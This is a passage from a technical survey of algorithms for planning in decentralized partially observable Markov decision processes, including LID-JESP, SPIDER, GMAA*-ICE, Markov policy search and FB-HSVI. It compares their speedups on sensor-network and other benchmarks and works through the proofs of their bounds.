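Nair and colleagues ran three local searches on all three networks. Their own is LID-JESP (locally interacting distributed joint equilibrium search for policies), which works as follows:

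1. Every agent starts with a random policy and sends it to its neighbours.
2. Each agent finds its best reply to its neighbours' current policies and calculates how much its neighbourhood utility would rise if it switched.
3. Neighbours compare these gains, and an agent switches only if its gain is the largest in its neighbourhood.
4. The cycle repeats until no agent can gain.

Two agents that switch in the same cycle are never neighbours, so locality of interaction guarantees that their gains add up. The team's value rises until the search reaches a local optimum, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. On the two-step chain, for example, the search could stop at the plan worth 66 instead of the best one.

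The other two searches served as benchmarks. One was JESP, an older method in which a central planner improves one agent's policy at a time and ignores the graph. The other was LID-JESP on a fully connected graph, where every agent treats all the others as neighbours. All three searches ran five times each, from the same set of random starting policies.

### Where the tenfold speedup came from

At the longer horizons, LID-JESP was about ten times faster than either benchmark. The comparison with the fully connected version is more informative, because that version runs the same algorithm and differs only in its graph.

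Most of the speedup probably came from reducing the computation needed to find each best reply. To find its best reply, an agent has to consider every observation history that its neighbours might have. At the last step of a six-step plan, each sensor has taken five readings and has 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. A middle sensor in the chain of four has two neighbours, so it must consider 32² = 1,024 combinations of their histories. On a fully connected graph it would have three neighbours and 32,768 combinations. The ratio between these two counts doubles with every extra step, which fits the finding that the speedup was largest at long horizons. In the chain of three, only the end sensors benefit, because the middle sensor already has both other sensors as neighbours.

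Locality also lets agents that are not neighbours switch at the same time. Nair and colleagues counted the cycles and best replies at T = 2:

| Network | Search | Cycles | Best replies computed | Agents switching per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four | LID-JESP | 3.4 | 13.6 | 1.41 |
| | LID-JESP, fully connected | 4.8 | 19.2 | 1 |
| | JESP | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.44 |
| P of five | LID-JESP | 4.2 | 21 | 1.19 |
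| | LID-JESP, fully connected | 5.8 | 29 | 1 |
| | JESP | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.47 |

In the chain of four, both versions of LID-JESP made about 4.8 switches in total, but the version with the true graph took fewer cycles and computed about 30 percent fewer replies. That reduction is too small to explain a tenfold speedup. JESP computed the fewest replies but was still slower at the longer horizons, so the time taken to compute each reply seems to matter more than the number of replies.

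Kim and colleagues later timed their link-by-link calculation of best replies on the same kind of problem. In a cross of five sensors, the central one has four neighbours. At the last step of a four-step plan (T = 4), each neighbour has 8 possible histories. Handling the neighbours jointly means considering 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, while handling each link separately requires only 4 × 8 = 32 entries. In this network, the method cut the running time at T = 4 by more than a factor of ten without changing the value of the resulting plans.

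### GOA against the local searches

GOA was orders of magnitude slower than LID-JESP, and also much slower than both benchmarks, which ignore the graph. This is because GOA enumerates whole policies and the local searches do not. When its neighbours' policies are fixed, a sensor faces an ordinary POMDP. It can work backwards through its possible sequences of actions and readings, of which there are 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 for a three-step plan, instead of comparing 2,187 policies. For a six-step plan, there are 9,331 sequences and about 10³⁰ policies.

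The same growth in policies probably explains why GOA was not tested on the P network. The cutset there needs one sensor. If that is the sensor where the fifth joins the ring, two links remain, so GOA would examine 2P³ combinations. With four actions per sensor, that is about 9 × 10¹² at T = 3, compared with 14 million for the chain of four.

For the two chains, Nair and colleagues also compared the value of GOA's plan at T = 3 with the values from five runs of LID-JESP. The outcome of a run depended on its starting policies, so they suggest restarting LID-JESP several times and keeping the best plan. This is practical because each run is much faster than GOA. But restarts don't guarantee an optimal plan, and without knowing the optimal value, a team could not tell how far below it their plan fell.

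The tenfold speedup therefore applies to local search. Nair and colleagues did not time brute-force enumeration or run GOA on a fully connected graph, so they did not test the much larger savings expected for optimal planning based on the operation counts.

### SPIDER: an optimal search that skips policies

SPIDER (Search for Policies In Distributed EnviRonments) also finds an optimal joint policy, but it uses upper bounds to avoid evaluating most candidates. It first arranges the agents in a pseudo-tree, in which every link joins an agent to one of its ancestors or descendants. Agents in different branches therefore share no reward term, even if the original graph has cycles. In the P network, the ring becomes a single branch with an extra link from its lowest sensor back to its highest. SPIDER uses a rule of thumb to place the agents with the most links near the top.

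The search begins at the root. For each of the root's policies, the planner computes an upper bound on the whole team's reward if the root follows it. It then explores the policies in order, starting with the highest bound. To explore a policy, the planner holds it fixed and repeats the procedure for each child, down to the leaves, where it tries every possible policy. This produces a complete joint policy with a known value. From then on, the planner prunes (skips without exploring) any policy whose bound is lower than the best value found so far.

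To compute the bound for an agent's policy, the planner fixes that policy and those of the agent's ancestors, then assumes that every agent further down can see the full state. Those agents can choose the best action for each state instead of relying on noisy readings, so their part of the problem becomes an MDP. The planner calculates this separately for each link, so a lower agent with two links may take a different action for each, which can only raise the bound.

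Varakantham and colleagues prove that the bound is never too low by working backwards from the last step. There, the best action for a known state earns at least as much as the action the agent's real policy would select. For any earlier step, suppose the bound holds for all later steps. An agent that sees the state can choose the action with the highest total, while a real policy earns an average over the readings the agent might receive, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The bound therefore holds for every link and for their sum. This makes SPIDER optimal, because a policy whose bound is below a value already found cannot be part of a better plan.

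### Pruning on the two-step chain

The two-step sensor chain shows how much work a bound can save. Let sensor 2 be the root, with sensors 1 and 3 as its children, and consider the policy in which sensor 2 scans west twice. With full sight of target 1, sensor 1 would scan when the target is there and turn off when it is not. Sensor 2 would then be the only one to waste scans, so the two steps would earn

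0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 5 = 42.5 and 0.65 × 90 − 0.35 × 5 = 56.75.

Sensor 3 stays off, which gives a bound of 99.25. The most that the team can really earn with this policy is 95. The same calculation for all 27 policies of sensor 2 produces this order:

| Sensor 2's policy | Upper bound | Best real value |
|---|---|---|
| West, then west after "present" or east after "absent" | 106.09 | 97.47 |
| West, then west | 99.25 | 95 |
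| East, then east after "present" or west after "absent" | 92.72 | Not needed |
| The other 24 policies | Below 92.72 | Not needed |

The planner explores the first policy and finds a joint policy worth 97.47. It must also explore the second, because that policy's upper bound of 99.25 is higher, but it finds nothing better. The remaining 25 bounds are all below 97.47, so the search ends with a proof that the plan is optimal.

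Each policy SPIDER explores requires 27 link evaluations for sensor 1 and 27 for sensor 3. Exploring two policies takes 108 evaluations, while GOA needs 1,458 for the same chain. SPIDER must also compute the bounds, but it does so without listing any policies for sensors 1 and 3.

The planner must still compute a bound for every policy of the root before it can start, which is slow at longer horizons. A second version, SPIDER-ABS, reduces this work with abstract policies, which specify only some of an agent's actions and stand for every way of filling in the rest. It begins with policies that contain only a first action. It bounds each one by computing the usual bound for the first step and adding the highest possible reward for each remaining step.

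On the two-step chain, "off at the first step" stands for nine complete policies. The first step earns nothing and the second can earn at most 90, so once the planner has found the plan worth 97.47, it can discard all nine at once. It extends the other abstract policies one node at a time until it can discard or explore them. At T = 3, a single first action stands for 729 policies. The abstraction preserves optimality because an abstract policy's bound is at least as high as the value of every complete policy it represents.

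### SPIDER against GOA

Varakantham and colleagues tested the optimal planners on five sensor networks at T = 3, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per run. In the two star-shaped networks, one central sensor has a link to each of the others.

| Network | GOA | SPIDER-ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | Finished | 230 times faster than GOA |
| Chain of four | Finished | 58 times faster than GOA |
| Star of four | Did not finish | Finished |
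| Star of five | Did not finish | Finished |
| P of five | Did not finish | Did not finish |

SPIDER-ABS, which adds abstraction to SPIDER, was about twice as fast as plain SPIDER on both chains. This implies that plain SPIDER was roughly 115 times faster than GOA on the chain of three and 29 times faster on the chain of four, so most of the speedup over GOA came from the bounds.

The speedup was smaller on the longer chain. This may be partly because SPIDER, as published, does not store a child's results for reuse as GOA does. In a chain of four with a middle sensor as the root, one end sensor is two levels down, and SPIDER has to search that sensor's replies again for every pair of policies it explores above it. Without pruning, this would take P³, or about 10¹⁰, evaluations at T = 3, compared with GOA's 14 million in total. SPIDER was still much faster than GOA, so it must have pruned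 nearly all of these evaluations. The test covers only two chains, which is too few to tell how the speedup changes with team size.

GOA finished the chain of four but not the star of four, although both are trees with three links, probably because the star has more policies to evaluate. Its central sensor has neighbours in three directions and so needs a fourth action, which gives it 16,384 policies at T = 3 instead of 2,187. The star then requires about 7 times as many link evaluations as the chain, or 56 times as many if the outer sensors also have the fourth action.

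The P network was too hard for every optimal planner. Its sensors also have the larger number of policies, and its ring makes a branch four sensors deep. Without pruning, SPIDER would have to examine about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations along that branch (P⁴, where P is the number of policies per sensor).

All of these exact results come from one kind of problem, with two targets, at most five sensors and a horizon of three. The choice of problem matters more for SPIDER than for GOA, whose operation count does not depend on the probabilities. SPIDER's bound ignores the noise in the lower agents' readings, so it should prune less when sensors are poor and a good plan earns far less than a team that could see the targets perfectly. The 2007 tests did not vary the sensors' error rates.

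### Giving up some value for speed

SPIDER also has two approximate versions, which prune more aggressively but limit the resulting loss. VAX (value approximation) prunes a policy if its bound is less than a user-chosen ε above the best value so far. PAX (percentage approximation) prunes a policy if δ percent of its bound is less than the best value so far. On the two-step chain, VAX with ε = 2 would skip the policy "west, then west", since its bound, 99.25, is less than 97.47 + 2. PAX with δ = 98 would skip it too, since 98 percent of 99.25 is about 97.27, which is less than 97.47. Either version would finish after exploring a single policy, without losing any value.

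VAX guarantees a plan within ρε of the optimum, where ρ is the number of leaves in the pseudo-tree. The search at each leaf may return a reply up to ε worse than the best one, and the losses from separate branches add up. Agents higher in the tree do not increase this limit. If the planner prunes such an agent's best policy, the loss is less than ε, and if it explores that policy, the only loss comes from the branches below. Varakantham's (2007) doctoral thesis, *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, gives a longer version of the proof and likewise attributes the whole error to the agents below the root.

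PAX guarantees at least δ percent of the optimal value. This guarantee does not weaken as the tree gains leaves. If δ is 80, for example, a plan that earns at least 80 percent of the best value in every branch also earns at least 80 percent of the total. A percentage only makes sense if the optimal value is positive. The sensor teams can always earn 0 by turning off, so their optimal value is never negative.

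In the tests at T = 3, Varakantham and colleagues set ε to 30 and δ to 80. On the star of five, VAX was 15 times faster than SPIDER-ABS, and PAX was 8 times faster. Both came very close to the optimal value on the chain of three and the star of four, and lost less than 20 percent on the other networks. No planner had found the optimum for the P network, so they measured the loss there against an upper bound.

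The tests also covered the approximate versions at T = 4. On the chain of three, lowering δ from 70 to 30 made PAX 170 times faster. On the star of four, raising ε from 60 to 140 made VAX 73 times faster. The value of the plans did not change in either case, although the guarantees became much weaker. The star has three leaves, so VAX with ε = 140 guarantees only a plan within 420 of the optimum. With the rewards of the 2005 tests, two targets could yield at most 640 over four steps. The plans may well have been much better than guaranteed, but there was no optimal value at T = 4 to compare them with.

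### No general solver in the tests

GOA and SPIDER both use the graph, so the 230-fold and 58-fold speedups measure the benefit of pruning, not of locality. Measuring how much locality helps optimal planning would require running the same optimal planner with and without the graph, as the 2005 tests did for LID-JESP, or timing a general Dec-POMDP solver on the same networks. Neither the 2005 paper nor the 2007 paper made either comparison.

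Varakantham and colleagues discuss an existing optimal solver, MAA\*, a general search from 2005. Like GMAA\*, it extends joint policies one time step at a time, while SPIDER fixes one agent's complete policy before moving to the next. They point out that MAA\* cannot exploit the interaction graph and that its developers had demonstrated it only with two agents. These limits make it reasonable to expect SPIDER to be faster on larger networks, but Varakantham and colleagues did not time MAA\* on any of them.

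Dibangoye and colleagues also did not test their 2012 prediction that GOA would probably outperform general solvers when interactions are mainly binary. They described GOA as the only optimal algorithm for ND-POMDPs, and repeated this in 2014. That was a mistake, because the 2007 paper had already proved SPIDER optimal. It had also shown SPIDER to be far faster than GOA on both chains. Even if a general solver beat GOA on a network of pairs, it might still lose to SPIDER, which uses the same graph.

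## General solvers, and tests on teams in which everyone interacts

General Dec-POMDP solvers don't take an interaction graph as input, and their designers have mostly aimed for longer horizons rather than larger teams. The best of them never list an agent's complete policies, which is the step that stops GOA.

### Extending a joint policy one step at a time

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA\**, a paper that first appeared in 2005, introduced the first heuristic search that is guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP. MAA\*, or multiagent A\*, works with partial joint policies, which fix what every agent does in the first few steps and leave the rest open:

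1. The search starts with a list that contains only the empty joint policy.
2. It takes the partial policy with the highest bound from the list. The bound is the exact expected reward for the steps already fixed, plus an optimistic estimate for the steps that remain.
3. It extends this policy by one step in every possible way, with one new partial policy for each joint decision rule, and puts the results on the list.
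4. When the extensions reach the last step, it keeps the best complete policy and discards everything on the list with a lower bound.
5. It stops when the list is empty.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that if the estimate for the remaining steps is never too low, the bound on a plan's total value is never too low either. The search therefore cannot discard the start of a plan that would beat the best one found so far. GMAA\*, the generalized version of this search, models each extension of a partial plan as a collaborative Bayesian game.

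Planners obtain the optimistic estimate by giving the agents more information than they will have. On the two-step sensor chain, suppose sensors 1 and 2 scan target 1 at the first step while sensor 3 is off and learns nothing. This step earns 40, and the best plan that begins this way is worth 97.47. Three common assumptions about the second step give these bounds:

| What the sensors know at the second step | Bound on the whole plan |
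|---|---|
| Where both targets are | 112.59 |
| All the readings so far | 106.64 |
| Their own readings, and the others' readings one step late | 97.47 |

The last bound is exact because, in a two-step plan, a reading delayed by one step arrives after the plan has ended. With the loosest bound, the search can discard 21 of the 27 first steps once it has the plan worth 97.47. It extends each of the other six in 3⁶ = 729 ways, so it examines 4,374 joint policies instead of 19,683. On the same chain, GOA needs 1,458 link evaluations and SPIDER needs 108.

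Even with a good bound, the number of extensions grows with each step. Three sensors have 27 joint decision rules at the first step, 729 at the second, 531,441 at the third and about 2.8 × 10¹¹ at the fourth. Extending a policy to the last step is therefore almost as much work as enumerating all the joint policies. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) quotes an earlier conclusion by Seuken and Zilberstein that MAA\* can plan at best one step further than brute force.

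### Merging histories that call for the same action

GMAA\*-ICE, the algorithm in that paper, reduces the number of extensions in two ways. First, it merges equivalent histories. Two histories of one agent are equivalent if they imply the same joint probabilities for the state and the other agents' histories. The agent then has no reason to treat them differently, so the algorithm can choose one action for both.

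Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, shows how this happens. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can open either door or listen for the tiger, but listening indicates the wrong door 15 percent of the time. After listening twice, an agent has four possible histories. Two of them, "left, right" and "right, left", are equivalent because the tiger has not moved, so the order of the sounds gives no information. With three histories each instead of four, the agents have 3⁶ = 729 joint decision rules instead of 3⁸ = 6,561. Equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same new observation, so the planner can merge them at every step and never has to build the full set of histories.

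The second change is incremental expansion. GMAA\* creates every extension of a partial policy at once, although it never expands most of them. GMAA\*-ICE creates only the extension with the highest bound, then returns the parent to the list so that the next one can be created if needed. A second A\* search inside the first finds these extensions in order, from highest bound to lowest.

In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 4, GMAA\* took 563 seconds. Merging cut this to 0.27 seconds, and both changes together cut it to at most 0.01 seconds. At a horizon of 6, the algorithm ran out of memory with merging alone but finished in 46 seconds with both changes.

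How much merging histories helps depends on the problem. In a problem where two agents share a radio channel, all of an agent's histories merge into one, and Oliehoek and colleagues solved it for 900 steps. In a firefighting problem with short horizons, no histories merge.

Independent transitions and observations make it easier to merge an agent's histories if there is no outside state, because a history then matters only through the agent's belief about its own local state. In a hotel-booking problem of this kind, each agent always observes which of four local states it is in, so its histories never form more than four groups. The algorithm computes for this problem what the theorem on history-free policies proves for every transition-independent Dec-MDP.

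A hidden target removes this advantage because the sensors' histories are no longer independent. The target also moves, so the histories "present, absent" and "absent, present" generally lead to different beliefs. For such problems, Oliehoek and colleagues know of no way, short of running the algorithm, to predict how many histories will merge.

### Less work per history, or less work per agent

GOA and SPIDER handle one agent at a time. This reduces computation when the team is large and sparsely linked, but they must account for every history in an agent's policy. GMAA\*-ICE instead handles one time step at a time and must combine the choices of all the agents. It reduces computation when many histories are equivalent or the bounds are tight.

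Network methods work better for a row of ten sensors at T = 3. A general solver would have to consider 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, joint decision rules at the last step alone, while GOA finishes after 43 million link evaluations. The general method could work better for three sensors at T = 6, where each sensor has about 10³⁰ policies, far too many for GOA. If merging left each sensor with four groups of histories, a general solver would have to consider only 3¹² = 531,441 joint rules each time it extended a policy, however long the horizon.

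Oliehoek and colleagues also tested larger teams on the row of burning houses. GMAA\*-ICE did not use the problem's sparse graph. Within 12 hours per run, it solved the problem for four firefighters and four steps, which has about 10¹⁸ joint policies, and for six firefighters but only two steps. Oliehoek and colleagues report no solution for five firefighters and three steps, which has about 3 × 10¹⁰ joint policies. The algorithm thus handled far more joint policies when they came from a longer horizon than when they came from a larger team.

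### Markov policy search

In 2012, Dibangoye and colleagues presented Markov policy search, an optimal planner that handles larger teams without a sparse graph. It requires a transition-independent Dec-MDP, so it is not a general solver, but the reward may depend on every agent at once.

Since agents in this model can ignore their histories, a decision rule is a small table with one action for each local state. The planner can ignore histories as well. It only needs η(s), the probability that the team is in joint state s at the current step. If the team follows the joint decision rule σ, the distribution at the next step is

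η′(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) · η(s),

where the sum runs over all joint states s. The robots' movements may be random, but a given rule always turns one distribution into the same next distribution. The planner can therefore look for the best path through a series of distributions, in the following way:

1. It keeps an upper bound on the future reward from each distribution. At first, it obtains this bound by assuming that every agent can see the whole state.
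2. From the starting distribution, it picks the joint rule with the highest upper bound and updates the bound for that distribution.
3. It moves to the next distribution and repeats this until the last step.
4. The chosen rules form a complete joint policy. The value of the best such policy so far is a lower bound on the optimum.
5. It starts again from the beginning, and stops when the two bounds differ by no more than a chosen margin.

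Picking the rule in the second step is the hard part. Two robots on a 3×3 grid, with five actions each, have 5¹⁸ (about 4 × 10¹²) joint decision rules at every step. Dibangoye and colleagues avoid listing them by solving a constraint optimization problem. It has 18 variables, one for each robot in each cell, and each variable's value is the action that the robot takes there, whereas in GOA each variable stands for a whole policy. Each of the 81 joint states contributes a payoff that depends on the two robots' actions in that state, weighted by the state's probability. Another term corrects the estimate for rules the search has already tried.

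### The tests of 2012

In the meeting problem, two robots on a grid have to reach the same cell as soon as possible. Dibangoye and colleagues compared their planner with GMAA\*-ICE, with bilinear programming and with incremental policy generation, a general method that builds policies backwards from the last step. The times for the 3×3 grid are in seconds, and a dash means that the paper gives no result:

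| Horizon | Markov policy search | GMAA\*-ICE | Bilinear programming | Incremental policy generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.02 | 34.7 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.37 | 192.8 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 4.38 | 571.2 | 600 |
| 6 | 0.159 | – | 1,160.6 | – |
| 10 | 0.309 | – | 3,938.5 | – |
| 1,000 | 33.59 | – | – | – |

At T = 5, Markov policy search was about 33 times faster than GMAA\*-ICE, 4,358 times faster than bilinear programming and 4,580 times faster than incremental policy generation. These ratios are approximate because the three other methods ran on different machines. The bilinear program was also a generic version, which, according to the paper, should be at most about ten times slower than the specialized one. Markov policy search would still be hundreds of times faster than the specialized version.

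The comparison with GMAA\*-ICE depends heavily on the horizon. At T = 3, GMAA\*-ICE was about five times faster than Markov policy search. Going from T = 4 to T = 5 multiplied GMAA\*-ICE's running time by 12 and increased Markov policy search's by 15 percent. On an 8×8 grid at T = 5, the gap was much smaller, at 12.55 seconds against 5.05. But GMAA\*-ICE has no results on that grid for longer horizons, while Markov policy search solved the problem for 100 steps in 215 seconds.

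All of these problems have two agents. To test larger teams, Dibangoye and colleagues generated random problems from several copies of a robot that collects cans and has to recharge its battery. They gave random rewards to selected combinations of a joint state and a joint action. Each reward depends on every robot, so it does not split into terms for smaller groups. With 100 problems at each of four densities of these rewards, the planner scaled to six robots at T = 10, taking about 5,000 seconds. On a more powerful machine, it scaled to ten robots, taking about 40,000 seconds. Denser rewards did not increase the solving time much.

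### What the absence of GOA means

Dibangoye and colleagues did not run GOA because, they said, all the agents in their benchmarks interact with all their teammates at all times. This is a good reason for the random problems. The interaction graph is a single link that contains the whole team, so even a version of GOA for larger groups would have to compare every joint policy. If each robot has two battery levels and three actions, as in the two-robot version of the problem, it has 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) history-free policies for ten steps, and ten robots have about 10⁹⁵ joint policies.

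On the grid problems, GOA is plain enumeration because there are only two agents. Each robot on the 3×3 grid has about 3 × 10³¹ policies at T = 5, even if policies don't depend on histories. The search is this large even though every interaction is binary, the condition under which GOA should do well according to the same paper.

GOA would therefore probably not have won if the 2012 tests had included it. But those tests provide no evidence about how the methods compare on sparse networks. A fair comparison would need at least three agents, with some pairs unconnected, and Markov policy search could not be included if the agents were sensors tracking hidden targets. The random problems do show that optimal planning for a larger team doesn't require a sparse graph. It is feasible for ten agents that all share every reward if each agent can ignore its past and has only a few local states.

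### General solvers since 2023

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RS-MAA\*, which extends a joint policy by choosing one action for one agent after one history at a time. For the second step of the sensor chain, it makes six choices, each among three actions, instead of one choice among 729 joint rules. The search tree becomes much deeper, but a good bound can eliminate a bad joint rule after only one or two of its actions have been chosen.

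Its bound assumes that the agents share all their observations once, at the current step, and then act without communicating. To compute the bound, the algorithm solves a shorter Dec-POMDP for each set of observations the agents might have shared. It can stop these smaller searches early, because the highest bound left on an unfinished search's list is still a valid upper bound. It also merges equivalent histories, as GMAA\*-ICE does.

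With one hour and 16 GB of memory per run, the longest horizons reported for the two planners were:

| Problem | GMAA\*-ICE | RS-MAA\* |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 6 | 12 |
| Recycling robots | 80 | 1,500 |
| Mars rovers | 4 | 9 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 5 | 6 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 4 (5 with other settings) |
| Firefighting, three houses | 7 | 6 |

Every benchmark in these tests has two agents, so the results don't show how well RS-MAA\* works for larger teams. Exploiting a problem's special structure can also make planning much faster. On the meeting grid, RS-MAA\* needed 12 seconds for six steps, which Markov policy search had solved in 0.16 seconds eleven years earlier.

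A planner can handle much longer horizons if it may return a plan slightly worse than optimal. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) let each agent remember only its latest observations and limited the number of partial policies in the search. They also computed an upper bound on the optimum by assuming that the agents learn the true state from time to time. For box pushing with horizons up to 100, their plans came within 1 percent of this bound.

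Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) made more progress on team size in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*. Their planner works with occupancy states and chooses one agent's decision rule at a time. It can take agent 1's rule into account when it chooses agent 2's, even though the agents will later act simultaneously and without communicating. This preserves optimality, because maximizing over the agents' rules one after another gives the same best joint rule as maximizing over all of them at once.

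The planner has an advantage in choosing each rule because it stores its estimates of future value as linear functions of the occupancy state. For any one of these functions, it can choose the agent's best action after each history separately. For a sensor with four histories and three actions, it computes 12 action values per function, while three such sensors have 3¹² joint rules. The work for one choice is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored functions, but a plan of T steps for n agents now takes nT choices. The occupancy state can also grow exponentially with the horizon.

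Peralez and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with joint and with sequential choices, for one hour on one processor core. With two agents, the sequential version handled all seven benchmarks at a horizon of 100, while the joint version ran out of time on two. At a horizon of 10, the sequential version produced plans for five agents in the tiger problem, seven in the recycling problem and four on a small grid, but the joint version ran out of time on all three.

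These plans may not be optimal, because the algorithm guarantees a near-optimal policy only as running time grows without limit. For Dec-Tiger with two agents and ten steps, its value of 15.18 matches the optimum found by Koops and colleagues. With five agents, its plan was worth −0.16 for six steps and −5.43 for eight. The eight-step plan was apparently suboptimal, because the team could have followed the six-step plan and then listened twice, which appears to lower the value by 4, for a total of −4.16. The team sizes therefore show only how many agents the method can handle in an hour.

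Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly carries these ideas to other kinds of problem:

- *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) turns to teams whose actions have certain outcomes, and notes that general methods often struggle with large problems of this kind.
- *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) applies sequential choices to games between two opponents.
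- *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) extends RS-MAA\* to teams whose members can sometimes communicate, with known probabilities.

Karabulut and Braun do address team size. In their example of twelve interchangeable agents, counting how many agents follow each policy leaves only 50,388 cases to consider. For a fixed horizon, the number of cases grows only polynomially with team size, but it still rises steeply with the horizon.

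Neither Koops and colleagues nor Peralez and colleagues included a sensor network in their benchmarks. RS-MAA\* accepts any Dec-POMDP, so it could run on the chains of three and four sensors that GOA and SPIDER solved at T = 3. Its results on two-agent problems don't indicate which planner would be faster on those chains.

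## A general solver that is given the network structure

Feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI) is a general solver that accepts any Dec-POMDP. It treats the team's problem as that of a single central planner who chooses decision rules for every agent without seeing any of their observations. In 2014, Dibangoye and colleagues ran FB-HSVI on networks of up to fifteen sensors, both with and without giving it the interaction graph.

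### From a team problem to a deterministic one

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, give the full account of the method, which first appeared in a 2013 conference paper of the same name by Dibangoye and colleagues. The planner can't predict which readings the agents will receive, but it can calculate how likely each combination is. The occupancy state η(s, h) is the probability that the world is in state s and the team has the joint observation history h, given the decision rules chosen so far. If the planner now chooses the joint decision rule σ, the next occupancy state is

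η′(s′, ho) = Σ η(s, h) · P(s′ | s, σ(h)) · O(o | σ(h), s′),

where the sum runs over all states s. The expected reward for the step is the sum of η(s, h) · R(s, σ(h)) over all states and histories.

As in Markov policy search, the current distribution and the joint decision rule determine the next distribution, but here the distribution must include the agents' histories. These distributions, called occupancy states, are the states of a deterministic MDP, the occupancy MDP, whose actions are joint decision rules.

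Solving the occupancy MDP also solves the Dec-POMDP. The reward for a step and the next occupancy state depend on earlier decisions only through the current occupancy state η, so two sequences of earlier decisions that lead to the same η have the same best continuation. The agents still act on their own histories and never need to know η.

### Why the optimal value function is convex

Fix a continuation π, which tells every agent what to do from now on after each of its possible histories. Let Vπ(s, h) be the expected future reward if the state is s and the joint history is h. The planner expects to earn

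Σ η(s, h) · Vπ(s, h),

which is a linear function of η, because the numbers Vπ(s, h) do not depend on η. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions over all continuations. There are finitely many of them, so the optimal value function consists of flat pieces and is convex.

In the sensor chain, for example, suppose one step is left, no sensor has a useful reading, target 2 is in place with probability 0.575 and target 1 with probability p. On average, scanning target 1 earns 100p − 10 and scanning target 2 earns 36. The optimal value is the larger of the two, so it stays at 36 until p reaches 0.46 and then rises in a straight line.

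This shape lets a solver reuse results from one occupancy state at others. Any continuation gives a lower bound on the optimal value at every occupancy state, because the team could follow it from there. Convexity gives upper bounds between points where the value is known. Suppose the value is 40 at p = 0.5 and 90 at p = 1. Since 0.65 = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, the value at p = 0.65 is at most 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55, which is the exact value in this case.

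### Closing the gap between two bounds

FB-HSVI searches much as Markov policy search does, using an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. Each pass follows the joint decision rules that look best under the upper bound, then retraces the path to update the lower bounds. The search ends when the two bounds meet at the starting state, though in practice a gap of 0.01 is small enough.

A path can end early if the bounds meet at the current occupancy state, or if the rewards so far plus the upper bound on the remaining rewards do not exceed the value of the best plan found.

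Each pass settles at least one more occupancy state. Only finitely many are reachable, so the search must end, although the number of passes can be doubly exponential in the horizon. If a user stops the search early, the current plan is still guaranteed to be within the remaining gap of the optimum.

The "feature-based" part of the name refers to merging histories. FB-HSVI merges equivalent histories, as GMAA\*-ICE does, and also looks for the shortest run of recent actions and observations that preserves all the relevant information. In the recycling-robot problem, this second step left at most 6 joint histories at any horizon, while merging equivalent histories alone left up to 38, and the number kept growing. Without any merging, the solver could plan at most four steps on any benchmark. With merging, FB-HSVI planned ten steps of Dec-Tiger in 66 seconds and 100 steps of the recycling-robot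 problem in 3 seconds.

The reported optima may not be reliable, however. For ten steps of box pushing, the 2013 paper gives a value of 220.45 and the 2016 article gives 223.74, each stated to be within 0.01 of the optimum. Peralez and colleagues later found a plan with a value of 224.26, so neither earlier value was that close unless the benchmark changed between papers.

### Two costly operations

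All the benchmarks in the 2013 and 2016 papers have two agents. For larger teams, Dibangoye and colleagues identify choosing a joint decision rule and tracking the occupancy state as the two operations that take most of the effort.

In a row of ten sensors, each sensor has four possible histories at the third step, so the team has 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint histories. The occupancy state needs a probability for each combination of joint history and world state. There are also 3⁴⁰ joint decision rules. FB-HSVI avoids listing the rules by solving a constraint optimization problem, but every joint history contributes its own payoff, and each payoff depends on the actions of all ten sensors.

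Tracking remains a problem for recent methods. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* calls it a major bottleneck even when the outcome of every action is certain, because uncertainty about the starting state alone can produce many possible observation sequences.

### Splitting the occupancy state by link

An ND-POMDP allows the planner to replace the occupancy state with a set of smaller distributions. For a link l, the marginal ηₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ) is the probability of the members' local states, the unaffectable state and the members' histories. It is the sum of η over everything that concerns the other agents only. The 2014 theorem states that the value of any joint policy is

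Vπ(η) = Σₗ Σ ηₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ) · Vₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ),

where the inner sum runs over sₗ, sᵤ and hₗ. The numbers Vₗ are the link values from Proposition 1. Each link therefore contributes a linear function of its own marginal.

The induction starts after the last step, where all values are 0. We then assume that the formula holds one step later and consider the two parts of the value at the current step.

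The first part is the immediate reward, Σ η(s, h) · Σₗ Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, πₗ(hₗ)). Each link's reward does not depend on the states or histories of agents outside that link, so summing over those states and histories turns η into ηₗ.

The second part is the future value, which by assumption is a sum of linear functions of the next marginals. With pᵤ and pᵢ as before for the probabilities of the unaffectable state's next value and of agent i's next state and observation, transition and observation independence give

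η′ₗ(s′ₗ, s′ᵤ, hₗoₗ) = Σ ηₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ) · pᵤ · (the product of pᵢ over the members of l),

where the sum runs over sₗ and sᵤ. The next marginal is thus a linear function of the present marginal for the same link. Substituting it into the future value gives another linear function of ηₗ, and adding the immediate reward completes the step.

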